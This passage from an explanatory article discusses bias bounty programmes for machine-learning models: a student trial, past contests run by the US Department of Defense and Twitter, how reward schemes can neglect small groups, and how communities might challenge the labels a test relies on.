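They also tried the system with 83 students in 36 teams, but left out the guard and showed the teams their results on the test data. One of the best teams got 15 updates accepted and reduced the error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Almost all of that reduction came from its first two groups, men and women, which together include everyone, so those updates replaced a weak starting model. The other 13 groups lowered the error by 0.3 points in total, and some of that may be luck because there was no guard. Teams that combined their own exploration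 of the data with automated searches did better than teams that only used automated searches, which is some evidence that people notice groups that programs miss.

### What a challenger needs

A challenger needs access to the model, and the labelled cases and skill to train a better one. Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes between 2021 and 2024, all run by American organisations. Four were open to the public, but most winners had technical backgrounds, often in AI. The US Department of Defense required no coding for its contest on a language model, but the winner was still a security professional, whose findings included discrimination against pregnant women. Twitter, the only company to have run a bounty on its own system, gave participants one week and shared $7,000 among five winners.

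Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would let a challenger point to some bad predictions. The program would then try to describe the group those predictions belong to and train a better model for it. Challengers would need much less skill, but they would still need labelled cases.

Rewards can also steer challengers away from small groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose to pay in proportion to the group's share of the population times the improvement. This limits the total cost in advance, but finding a group a tenth the size earns a tenth as much for the same improvement. Twitter's contest gave more points for harms that affect more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, criticised this for discouraging people from looking for harms to groups such as trans people. An organiser could instead pay according to the error per member, with a fixed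 minimum for any group that passes the test.

A challenge can only show that a model is wrong according to the organiser's labels. In the earlier example, outsiders labelled 30% of the dialect's comments toxic, while its speakers labelled only 10% toxic. A speaker who submits a model that gives these comments a score of 0.1 will lose, because the test cases use the outsiders' labels. People who disagree with the labels therefore need a way to challenge them by submitting judgments from their own community. No test set can settle that dispute, and the developer who bought the original labels is a poor judge of it. An independent body that includes members of the community would be a better judge.
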